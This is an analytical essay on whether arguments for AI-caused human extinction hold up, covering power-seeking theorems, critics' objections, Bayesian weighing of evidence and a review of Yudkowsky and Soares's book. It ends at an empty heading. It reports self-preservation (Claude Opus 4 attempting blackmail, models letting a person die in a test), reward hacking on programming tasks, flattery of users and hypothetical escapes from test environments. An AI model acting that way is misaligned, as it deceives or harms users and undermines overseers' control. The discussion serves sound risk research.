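Researchers have treated one step of the basic case, instrumental convergence, in fully mathematical terms. The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They wanted to find out whether the worry about power-seeking machines rests on anything more than imagining that machines are like people.

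They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and its actions, sometimes along with chance, determine which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to an ending called Off, or carry on and then choose between endings A, B and C. It will stay in its ending forever and cares only about the reward there. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the four endings. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and carrying on is the best policy in the other 18. That share is three quarters for any four different rewards. If carrying on led to 99 endings instead of three,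 it would be the best policy in 99 percent of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues' result about "most reward functions" is a claim of this kind. The result holds in the example because the branch for carrying on contains a copy of the branch for switching off. If we swap the labels Off and A, the agent can get anything by carrying on that it could previously get by switching off, as well as B or C. They proved that whenever one option contains a relabelled copy of another, and the agent can't reach either set of states by some other action, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the larger option as favour the smaller one.

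They illustrate this with an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. In the right-hand room it can stay in either of two positions or move between them. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one position and must leave the other as soon as it arrives. The options in the right-hand room therefore include a copy of those in the left-hand room, which include a copy of being shut down. As a result, most reward functions favour right over left, and either room over shutdown.

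They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

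Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which optimal agents tend not to seek power. In one small environment, the agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the first is optimal with a probability of 1/3, and moving to the second with a probability of 2/3, because seeking power can be a detour. An informal argument could easily have missed this, since the definition of power is about achieving goals and it may seem obvious that optimal agents seek it.

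The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, which no trained network does in a complicated environment. It also assumes that we know every state of the environment and which states lead to which, and that we have some distribution over the rewards the agent might be pursuing. For any starting distribution, the theorem describes what happens under most shuffles of it. To infer the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown, we also need a reason to think its training was about as likely to produce one shuffle as another.

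Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large AI systems might seek power, and left it to future work to extend the theory to policies that systems actually learn. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár attempted this in 2023. They proved that a trained agent would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they assumed that it had learned a goal consistent with its training rewards, and they made other simplifying assumptions.

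### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Carlsmith's most sceptical reviewer, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if the theorems are correct, they don't support the claim that the case for catastrophe needs. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

1. Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
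2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So the first claim doesn't establish the second. The second doesn't establish the third either, since most people pursue some money and influence but hardly any try to rule the world.

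The theorems are mainly about shutdown, which Thorstad places at a later stage of the argument. Resistance to being switched off helps explain why nobody can stop an AI that is already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Another objection uses an environment that Thorstad calls Dreamland, in which a large network of states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and all it does there is count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. We could then make agents safe by giving them the option of counting sheep. If this sounds absurd, it's presumably because a sensible agent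 would see that all these states are much the same. But then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it.

A defender could reply that the agent's goals will concern the outside world. Nothing in Dreamland affects the outside world, so all of Dreamland would count as one outcome, whereas staying active would lead to many different ones. It seems reasonable to assume that an AI built by a company to do useful work would have goals about the outside world. But the theorem doesn't include this assumption, and adding it means relying on a claim about what training produces.

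Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show how easily the agent could have had different ones. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers turns him into a robber, but doesn't show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more shuffles that favour crime, without making him any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system with reasonably good training is in a similar position.

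This is a strong objection to treating the fraction of shuffles as a probability. The comparison with a decent person is less convincing, because it assumes that training works roughly as well as a good upbringing, and people who fear misaligned AI deny that. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. But he also notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them, and so would give the same answer.

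J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reached a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. As Thorstad summarises it, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but denies that this gives them a reason to disempower people, since doing so can also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow thinks that showing AI will seek power in a troubling sense requires further assumptions about its goals.

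### Tarsney's more general treatment

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) discusses both critics, including an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and tries to work out what is still true given their criticisms. He drops the assumption that agents maximise a running total of rewards. His agents are utility maximisers, the kind of system that Grace thought the basic case needs, and they move through a decision tree caring only about the final outcomes. To represent our ignorance of their goals, he picks the goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and almost no chance that an agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

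An agent's power depends on the lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney considers several ways one position can be more powerful than another, and two of them show the pattern.

**Inclusion.** One position offers every lottery that the other does, plus at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, but isn't certain to, because it may not want any of the extra ones.

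Under interiority, one position expands the set of lotteries available to the agent in every direction, so the agent can do a little better whatever it wants. An agent with random goals will almost certainly choose that position, and will accept at least some small risk to get it.

Survival usually fits the second description, because a dead agent has only one lottery available, and it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. This makes precise the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive.

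Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't mention these results, but some of his objections are weaker against them. Neither definition relabels any outcomes, so Dreamland doesn't count as more powerful than the rooms just because it is larger. The result about interiority holds for every agent that isn't completely indifferent, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. The bank robbery example still applies, however. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, in which case no goal of this kind would be certain to appeal to it.

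The stronger result applies to very few real choices, because nearly every action closes off something. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank all possible positions and predict which of them a random agent would prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions an agent could be in. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving a 1/12 chance of each of the others.

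An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome should choose the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, over the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent between the rest should choose the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position is more attractive depends on whether agents tend to accept most outcomes or only a few, and we can't learn that from a theorem based on the assumption that we know nothing about their goals.

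An important exception is an agent that could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would give it a reason to want that power, and it would hold back only if it expected to do very well anyway or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Grace's objection that taking over the universe is too hard to be worth considering therefore applies here as well. Tarsney's results are very informative about what future AI systems will do if those systems have a good chance of near-total power, but much less so if they live among many others of similar strength, as people do.

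One agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. An argument that a power-seeking AI would disempower people therefore has to add that the AI and the people want different things and that neither will give way. Tarsney doesn't defend that assumption, and he says he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe.

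### Precision and reach

Formalising the claim that power is useful for almost any goal has made it more believable but narrower. An informal version, on which AI with nearly any goal will seek power over humanity, covers every situation but is too vague to check. The formal versions by Turner and colleagues and by Tarsney can be checked line by line, but each describes an idealised agent facing certain kinds of choice. A reader who accepts every line can still ask whether the AI systems that companies build will resemble that agent, and further proofs are of limited help in closing this gap.

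Mathematics isn't the only way to make an argument precise. Chalmers, who in 2023 asked for the case for ruin as premises and a conclusion, had set out an argument about superintelligence in that form in 2010. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above human level soon after, absent defeaters.
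3. If there is AI above human level, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion is only that superintelligence will arrive, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligence to be good for humanity.

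In this form it's easy to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks that machines can never match the human mind rejects the first premise. Someone who expects governments to ban the research can accept all three premises and count the ban as a defeater. The third premise relies on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which sceptics about an intelligence explosion tend to reject. Thorstad rejected it in a separate 2025 paper, arguing that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

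The result depends heavily on this assumption. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more capable than the one before, AI is about 117 times as capable after fifty improvements. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, AI never becomes more than about 21 percent better than the first generation. Both sides can accept the logic of Chalmers's argument and both calculations, and still disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Settling that requires measuring how much each generation of AI helps to build the next.

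## How evidence can support a conclusion without a complete argument

Bensinger said that people expect AI ruin because of many lines of evidence, not a deduction. If he is right, the lack of a proof matters less than how strongly the evidence as a whole supports that conclusion, which we can work out using Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent credence in an extreme outcome, or odds of 1 to 19. They then learn three facts, each three times as likely if the outcome is coming as if it isn't. If the facts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 27. The odds become 27 to 19, which is a credence of about 59 percent. Any one of the facts alone would have raised it only to about 14 percent.

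This result depends heavily on the three facts being independent. Three newspapers that reprint the same agency report of a crash provide only one piece of evidence, unlike three people who saw it from different windows. If the three facts about AI all repeat one consideration, the total ratio is just 3 and the reader's credence should be about 14 percent. Many real cases fall in between, and the reader then has to estimate the second ratio as if they already knew the first fact, and the third as if they knew both. If the ratios are 3, 1.5 and 1.2, the total is 5.4 and the credence is 22 percent.

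Arguments for different claims about AI can rely on the same evidence. Some writers use human evolution to argue that training will produce unintended goals, and others use it to argue that a small gain in intelligence can bring sudden dominance. A reader who decides that evolution is a poor guide to AI should trust both claims less.

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges lists writing by people who doubt that AI doom is inevitable, and agrees with the blogger 1a3orn that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. Gyges tried to choose items that barely overlap, each of which would make doom considerably more plausible if it were wrong. Anyone can test the case for doom the same way, by asking how much of it would still hold if one item failed.

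The reader also has to count the evidence against the outcome. If they add two independent facts that are each three times as probable if the outcome isn't coming, these cancel two of the original three facts, and the credence falls from 59 percent back to 14 percent.

### Leaky buckets

The philosopher Antony Flew objected to combining several failed proofs of God's existence into one case, arguing that ten leaky buckets hold no more water than one.

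If someone could have written an invalid proof just as easily whether its conclusion was true or false, the proof has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten such proofs together still have a ratio of 1. Partial evidence for a conclusion has a ratio above 1, so several independent items can add up to substantial support. For a reader who starts at 5 percent, one item with a ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability to only about 6 percent, but ten independent items of that strength would raise it to about 42 percent.

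When a critic says that every argument for AI doom fails, it matters whether the arguments fail to prove doom or fail to make it any more likely. Richard Swinburne, who defended a cumulative case for God's existence, distinguished two kinds of inductive argument. According to an account that Gear (2010) quotes, a correct C-inductive argument raises the probability of its conclusion, and a correct P-inductive argument makes the conclusion more probable than not. Swinburne claimed only that his argument from the existence of the universe raised the probability that God exists, but he used it as part of a larger case that he thought made God's existence more probable than not.

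The extreme conclusion needs more than Swinburne's second standard, because "very likely" is stronger than "more likely than not". A reader who starts at 5 percent needs a combined likelihood ratio of 171 to reach 90 percent. Five independent items with a ratio of 3 each would be enough, but five independent facts about the future of AI are hard to find.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

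Multiplying ratios sets no limit on how far a single line of reasoning, even a shaky one, can move a reader. Holden Karnofsky described a way to set one in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). GiveWell recommends charities, and he was explaining why it didn't just recommend whichever one did best in a single calculation.

In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a series of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several perspectives, see which choice each one supports, and give more weight to the more robust perspectives. Roughly, a perspective is robust if learning more would not change its conclusion.

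Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then adjusts for uncertainty. They halve the vaccine charity's figure twice. They cut the space charity's figure by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 percent because the organisation may be less competent, by 80 percent because experts favour the vaccine charity, and by 95 percent because charities like the vaccine charity have a better record. This leaves 1/8,000 of the space charity's original figure, which is still the higher of the two if it started more than 2,000 times as large as the vaccine charity's. That can easily happen when the benefits include all the people who might live in space.

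A cluster thinker considers the same facts but treats the speculative calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, however large the number it produces. The cluster thinker chooses the vaccine charity because it has several points in its favour that are more certain.

Someone who approaches AI in the first way and finds every premise of an argument like Dung's nearly certain will accept the extreme conclusion, even if most experts disagree. A cluster thinker will treat the argument as one perspective among several. Karnofsky was writing about decisions, but a person could limit an argument's effect on their credence in a similar way. Suppose they give the argument 20 percent of the weight and it implies a 95 percent chance of doom, while their other perspectives imply 2 percent. Their credence is then about 21 percent. If a defender improves the argument until it implies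 99.9 percent, their credence rises by only about one percentage point.

Even if nobody has found a flaw in the argument, the defender can persuade this person only by making them trust it more or by showing that quite different approaches lead to the same conclusion. Karnofsky gives similar advice to anyone arguing with a cluster thinker.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions mainly because one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of estimates. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten propositions in favour of signing up for cryonics and assigned each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, or if he overlooked a condition that unlikely, his result is far too high. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models. He then imagines a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a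 height would have enormous benefits. That person should do the normal thing whatever the calculation shows, because they would use the same impaired judgment to check it.

But conventional wisdom and past experience are least useful when something unprecedented is about to happen, so cluster thinkers may be slow to notice a new danger. Karnofsky himself at first resisted some people's views about the worst global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, and later decided that those people had done much more research than he'd realised. Cluster thinking is also hard for others to check. A cluster thinker who is asked for reasons may name one weak consideration out of dozens, because they can't list them all or say how much each one counts. Chalmers could fairly make this complaint about the kind of belief Bensinger described.

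Sequence thinking makes it much easier to see where people disagree, and it can lead to true conclusions that nobody expected. For these reasons Karnofsky thought the world needed more of it, even though he trusted cluster thinking more for choosing between options.

Limiting an argument's influence doesn't make its conclusion unlikely. Karnofsky says that cluster thinking doesn't turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. Someone can refuse to base their decisions on one argument for doom and still have no idea how likely doom is. The limit also applies to speculative arguments for safety. One essay on Gyges's list contains an argument that also relies on a long chain, in which each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so that people can stay in control indefinitely.

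### The demand for testable predictions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that hardly any of the support for Yudkowsky and Soares's case for doom comes from observation. They founded Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy.

They start from the claim that AI trained by anything like current methods will have goals very different from ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuing them. Because the claim is about current methods, they expect its defenders to support it with evidence from current systems. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't supplied one. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask anyone to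 produce a hostile superintelligence.

They say the pair failed to predict the arrival of today's language models, and also failed to predict that systems with such strong language and reasoning abilities would be easy to make friendly. They add that the theory most naturally predicts that AI systems will plot against humanity. But millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting.

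Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could raise the same doubt about anyone's friendliness. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence.

The comparison with the colleague is too generous to AI, because we already know a lot about what people tend to want, and most colleagues haven't spent months being rewarded for seeming kind. An AI is more like a job applicant whose coach has corrected every answer that sounded dishonest. The applicant may well be honest, but the interview is weaker evidence of honesty than an uncoached one would be. It is still some evidence, particularly if the applicant keeps behaving well in situations the coach never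 thought of.

Barnett and colleagues also give positive reasons for optimism. Natural selection could shape people's motives only through their genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, because it adjusts all the connections in a neural network directly. Through that kind of learning, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

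A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* wasn't convinced that being able to change every connection in a network gives developers precise control. Developers make those changes with a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard way of updating the network. Those instructions would easily fit in DNA, which similarly contains the instructions for building a brain that learns. To have precise control, developers also need to know what change to make.

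The other reason for optimism is that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power. An AI system could be as hard to shut down as Microsoft and still be unable to take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that stage, developers will be able to find and correct problems before any system could defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes AI will jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable, though it is weaker if systems at the intermediate stage learn to hide their faults.

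### Evidence nobody could have

One commenter accused Barnett and colleagues of insisting that only empirical evidence counts, and linked to the LessWrong post *Logical rudeness*. The post gives the example of someone who refuses to believe in evolution without a videotape of it and ignores all the fossils biologists have dug up.

Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with such demands in *Demands for Particular Proof* (2010). If a piece of evidence would make a claim more probable, its absence must usually make the claim less probable. A video of apes evolving into humans would support evolution, but the lack of one is not evidence either way, because nobody has a camera that can film the distant past. We expect no video whether evolution happened or not.

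Another commenter applied similar reasoning to AI. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absance today would be weak evidence that it will never appear. When researchers produce an early version of it in an experiment, critics call the experiment artificial, although it was meant only to show that the behaviour was possible.

This reply to Barnett and colleagues only partly succeeds, since they had already agreed that asking for evidence from a superintelligence would be unreasonable. But it shows that they can't treat the good behaviour of today's models as strong evidence against a theory that also predicts good behaviour from weak systems.

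The same reasoning applies to people who predict doom. Suppose someone thinks researchers had an 80 percent chance of seeing models attempt blackmail in tests if the case for doom is right, and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing blackmail should then double their odds on doom. But if the tests had found none, this person should have cut those odds to a third of what they were, because the chance of finding none was 20 percent if the case is right and 60 percent if it is wrong. Someone who wouldn't have lowered their odds after a clean result can't count the blackmail as support.

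Gyges complains that people who predict inevitable doom have never said what would prove them wrong. Years ago, many of them worried that an AI in somebody's basement might rapidly improve itself until it could overpower the world. Today's AI needs so much electricity and hardware that only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models. Gyges thinks this should have made people who predict doom less confident, as should the ease with which language models pick up human values. Since their position hasn't changed, Gyges infers that they don't base it on evidence.

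The complaint is fair to anyone whose confidence relied on the basement scenario, but it doesn't apply to someone who always expected the danger to come from large companies. A prediction can test two theories against each other only if the theories differ on it. Someone who said in 2010 that companies would build AI agents with broad abilities was making a risky prediction compared with people who thought this was a century away. But the prediction didn't distinguish them from optimists who expected the same agents to be safe. If the optimist and the pessimist expect the same things until the disaster, no earlier observation can favour either, and each is left with their prior. This is equally awkward for a pessimist or an optimist who is 95 percent sure.

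Some commenters questioned the motives behind the argument. One found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its authors had a company to promote. Another replied that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI, so the same accusation applies to MIRI. Barnett said that he had formed his main views before he stood to profit from them, and that social circles influence people more than money does. Readers can check his claims about gradient descent or the record of language models without knowing his motives, which nobody can verify. His interests matter more when he asks readers to trust his judgment, for example about how seriously to take a fault that developers haven't yet fixed.

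### The misbehaviour of 2025

At least two rivals to the case for doom also lead us to expect some misbehaviour from AI. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to have faults that developers will keep finding and fixing. A more worried person might expect misaligned AI to do great damage, but people to survive and regain control. A report of a model misbehaving helps us choose between these views only if the misbehaviour was more likely under one of them than under the others.

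Barnett and colleagues go through six cases from 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares offered as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. In one, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. This is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

Reward hacking is older than language models. A commenter on the forum cited a 1998 paper on a simulated bicycle rider that earned rewards for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 2004, researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it went back and forth along one straight section. These failures came from badly chosen rewards. Anyone familiar with them would have expected some cheating from later systems whatever they thought about extinction, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

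Other cases seem more relevant. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed. Instrumental convergence gives us a reason to expect such behaviour, since a system can't achieve its goals if it is replaced. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many characters who threaten people to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues think learning from human writing explains all six cases better, because blackmail and antisemitism are human vices.

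Further experiments could help distinguish the two explanations. If the models are imitating stories, they should misbehave mostly in situations that resemble stories, and training them on different examples should change their behaviour a lot. If they are pursuing goals, they should also misbehave in mundane situations, and the misbehaviour should become more consistent as models get better at planning.

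The human explanation isn't very comforting, though, because a single person with superhuman intelligence could also be a disaster, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. Barnett and colleagues argue that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept AI that is morally similar to humans. But that depends a lot on which humans the AI resembles, and one of the six cases is Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler".

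Their stronger point is that most conversations with chatbots contain no such behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training gives developers no control. In the remaining cases, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and language models drove some people into delusions. These cases show that training can miss its target. In Grace's terms, they show that *d* is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than the error people could survive.

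### What attacks on real systems would show

Some of the most alarming behavior by AI models in 2025 occurred in invented situations, so critics can say the models were only playing along. That would be harder to say if AI agents attacked a real computer system. For example, agents taking a test of hacking ability might escape the test environment and break into a company's network, and investigators might later conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

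Someone who expects doom could call this instrumental convergence, because the agents had a trivial aim and broke into other people's property to help achieve it. Someone who sees misbehaviour as an engineering fault could say that developers told the agents to hack and failed to isolate them properly, so this was reward hacking by agents with better tools. The investigators' conclusion would slightly favour the second explanation over the idea that the agents wanted power for a long-term plan. It wouldn't count against the first explanation, which doesn't require such a plan. Such an incident would be much stronger evidence against a third view, that people will reliably keep AI systems away from anything the systems could damage.

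Comparing an older model with a newer one would be more useful than a single incident. Suppose testers switch off the safeguards on both and run each through the same simulation many times. The older model carries out an attack that nobody requested in 5 percent of runs, and the newer one in 20 percent.

The figure should go down from one version to the next if developers reliably fix such faults, and go up, as it does in this example, if more capable agents are more willing to exceed their instructions. But the figures count completed attacks, so the older model might have tried just as often and failed more. In that case, the newer model is more skilful and no less obedient. The safeguards also matter, because a company can make a product safer by blocking dangerous actions without changing what the model tends to do, which would be a success for oversight rather than alignment.

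### The evidence of good behaviour

Language models follow most instructions well and usually do what the user meant, even when the request was badly worded. Gyges writes that nobody could convey human intentions and preferences to a computer ten years ago, but that people could by 2026. This is strong evidence against any argument for doom that relies on the claim that developers can't get an AI to understand what people want, or can't get an AI at any level of ability to act on it.

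Many defenders say they never held that version. They expected AI to understand human values, and thought the difficulty was getting a system to care about them once it was capable enough to do without people. In *Superintelligence*, published years before ChatGPT, Bostrom described AI systems that keep getting safer as they get smarter. Tests in a closed environment go well and people relax, until a system becomes capable enough to turn against them. So Barnett and colleagues are wrong if they think defenders invented this explanation only after language models turned out to be friendly. But even if the explanation is right, it only means that friendly behavior doesn't count against the theory, which is not a reason to believe it.

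Good behaviour can still be informative if we ask what caused it. Early language models were perhaps obedient only because they had little ability to pursue goals over long periods. If so, they should become less obedient as they become capable agents, whereas obedience that came from training should mostly persist. We can test these explanations on systems far too weak to threaten humanity, which is the kind of test Barnett and colleagues asked for. Ordinary office work would be a better setting than tests of hacking ability, which are unsuitable because they reward agents for breaking into things.

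We can judge repairs in a similar way. If developers train a model to stop cheating and it also stops in situations they didn't train it on, that supports Barnett and colleagues' view. If it learns to cheat only where nobody is checking, that supports the pessimists' view, even though both models would do equally well on the original test.

### How much of the argument this evidence affects

The evidence so far addresses some gaps in the basic case much more than others. Companies clearly want to build AI agents, which helps settle whether anyone would build them. Models also sometimes use unauthorised methods, such as cheating on programming tasks. It is less clear whether their underlying goals are bad or only their methods, and whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve.

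Evidence that settled one of Carlsmith's premises would still leave the others to be established. His six probabilities gave a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Suppose new evidence made a reader certain of the third premise, that building safe systems is much harder than building dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. With his other figures unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 13 percent. If the reader also became certain that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so, it would rise to about 25 percent. The remaining doubt is about how much damage these systems would do and whether people could recover from it.

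Some evidence would also raise the later figures. If an agent escaped attempts to isolate it and broke into a company, efforts to contain a stronger agent would look more likely to fail. But the people running the test might still be able to shut the agent down and find out what had happened. To support the step to extinction, researchers would need evidence that AI systems could do much harder things, such as keep themselves running while people tried to stop them and after those people were dead.

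## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies as a test case

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It is the best-known recent statement of the extreme conclusion, and many of its reviewers were already worried about AI. The first of its three sections explains the basic case, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and call for a worldwide halt to research that could lead to superintelligence. The book has only 233 pages, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. They answer further objections in a long online supplement.

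### The thesis and its conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes this conditional thesis in full. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when anyone will build a superintelligence, though they expect somebody to do it eventually.

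In *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of the book, Raymond Arnold points out that many supposed objections are compatible with this claim. For example, someone who expects researchers to understand neural networks far better before anyone builds a superintelligence could still agree that everyone would die if it were built with anything near present understanding. Arnold adds that if people survive because they learned useful things, their understanding was no longer near today's. But on that reading the thesis is very hard to refute, because any success would show that understanding had improved enough. To avoid this, its defenders would have to say in advance how much progress counts.

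Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the comments that the authors are clearly making a broader claim, that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a pause of many years. He expects AI systems to do a huge amount of research before superintelligence arrives, so the methods may be very different by then. He asked whether the thesis would still apply after a million AI systems, all somewhat smarter than a human, had each spent 100 years on the problem. Arnold admitted that his wording had blurred the narrow and broad claims a little, and agreed that people can reasonably disagree about how much has to change.

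The authors say in the supplement that their title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save them. They are still extremely confident. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure that building a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment would lead to an existential catastrophe. Harms adds that Yudkowsky opposes giving such figures and doesn't endorse this one.

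### The argument in five premises

The argument of the book can be written like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can read or set their goals directly.
2. Training a system to be generally capable gives it goals, and these will not be the ones its developers intended.
3. A world without humans is the best way to achieve such goals.
4. A superintelligence that tried to get rid of humanity would succeed.
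5. Developers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and with anything like present knowledge they will fail.

So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and knowledge, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares support most of these premises with comparisons. Engineers know how to train a model but not what its billions of numbers will make it do, just as parents know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but those people ended up craving ice cream. An AI with strange goals would no more happen to create a future full of flourishing people than we happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. Humans at war with it would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army.

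Changing Lanes' *Book Review* sets out nearly the same chain and points out that every premise must hold for the argument to work. If premises 2 to 5 each had a probability of 95 percent, given the earlier ones, all four would hold with a probability of about 81 percent. For that figure to reach 98 percent, each would need about 99.5 percent. Arnold likes that the authors often give several reasons for one premise, so a reader who rejects three still has to deal with the fourth. That makes individual premises more secure, but the argument still needs every premise.

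### Growing AI instead of designing it

Hardly anyone denies that trained networks are difficult to understand, but in *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier disputes what follows from this. Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien goals in 2006, when he assumed that people would design it by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If that is still his reason, Collier argues, it doesn't matter how developers build the systems that precede this self-improvement.

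She adds that growing AI might even make it safer, since models learn from human writing. So far their faults have looked quite human. Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend. When Collier wrote, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was openly hostile extremely rarely.

Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that AI minds are still alien and opaque, however fast or slowly they improve. This defends the first premise but doesn't show that it supports the second, which is where the argument now has a gap. If developers can't see a system's goals, they can't confirm that the goals are good, but they also have no particular reason to think they are bad. People can rationally keep a conclusion for a new reason, but Yudkowsky and Soares should say which reason they are relying on.

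### Goals nobody chose

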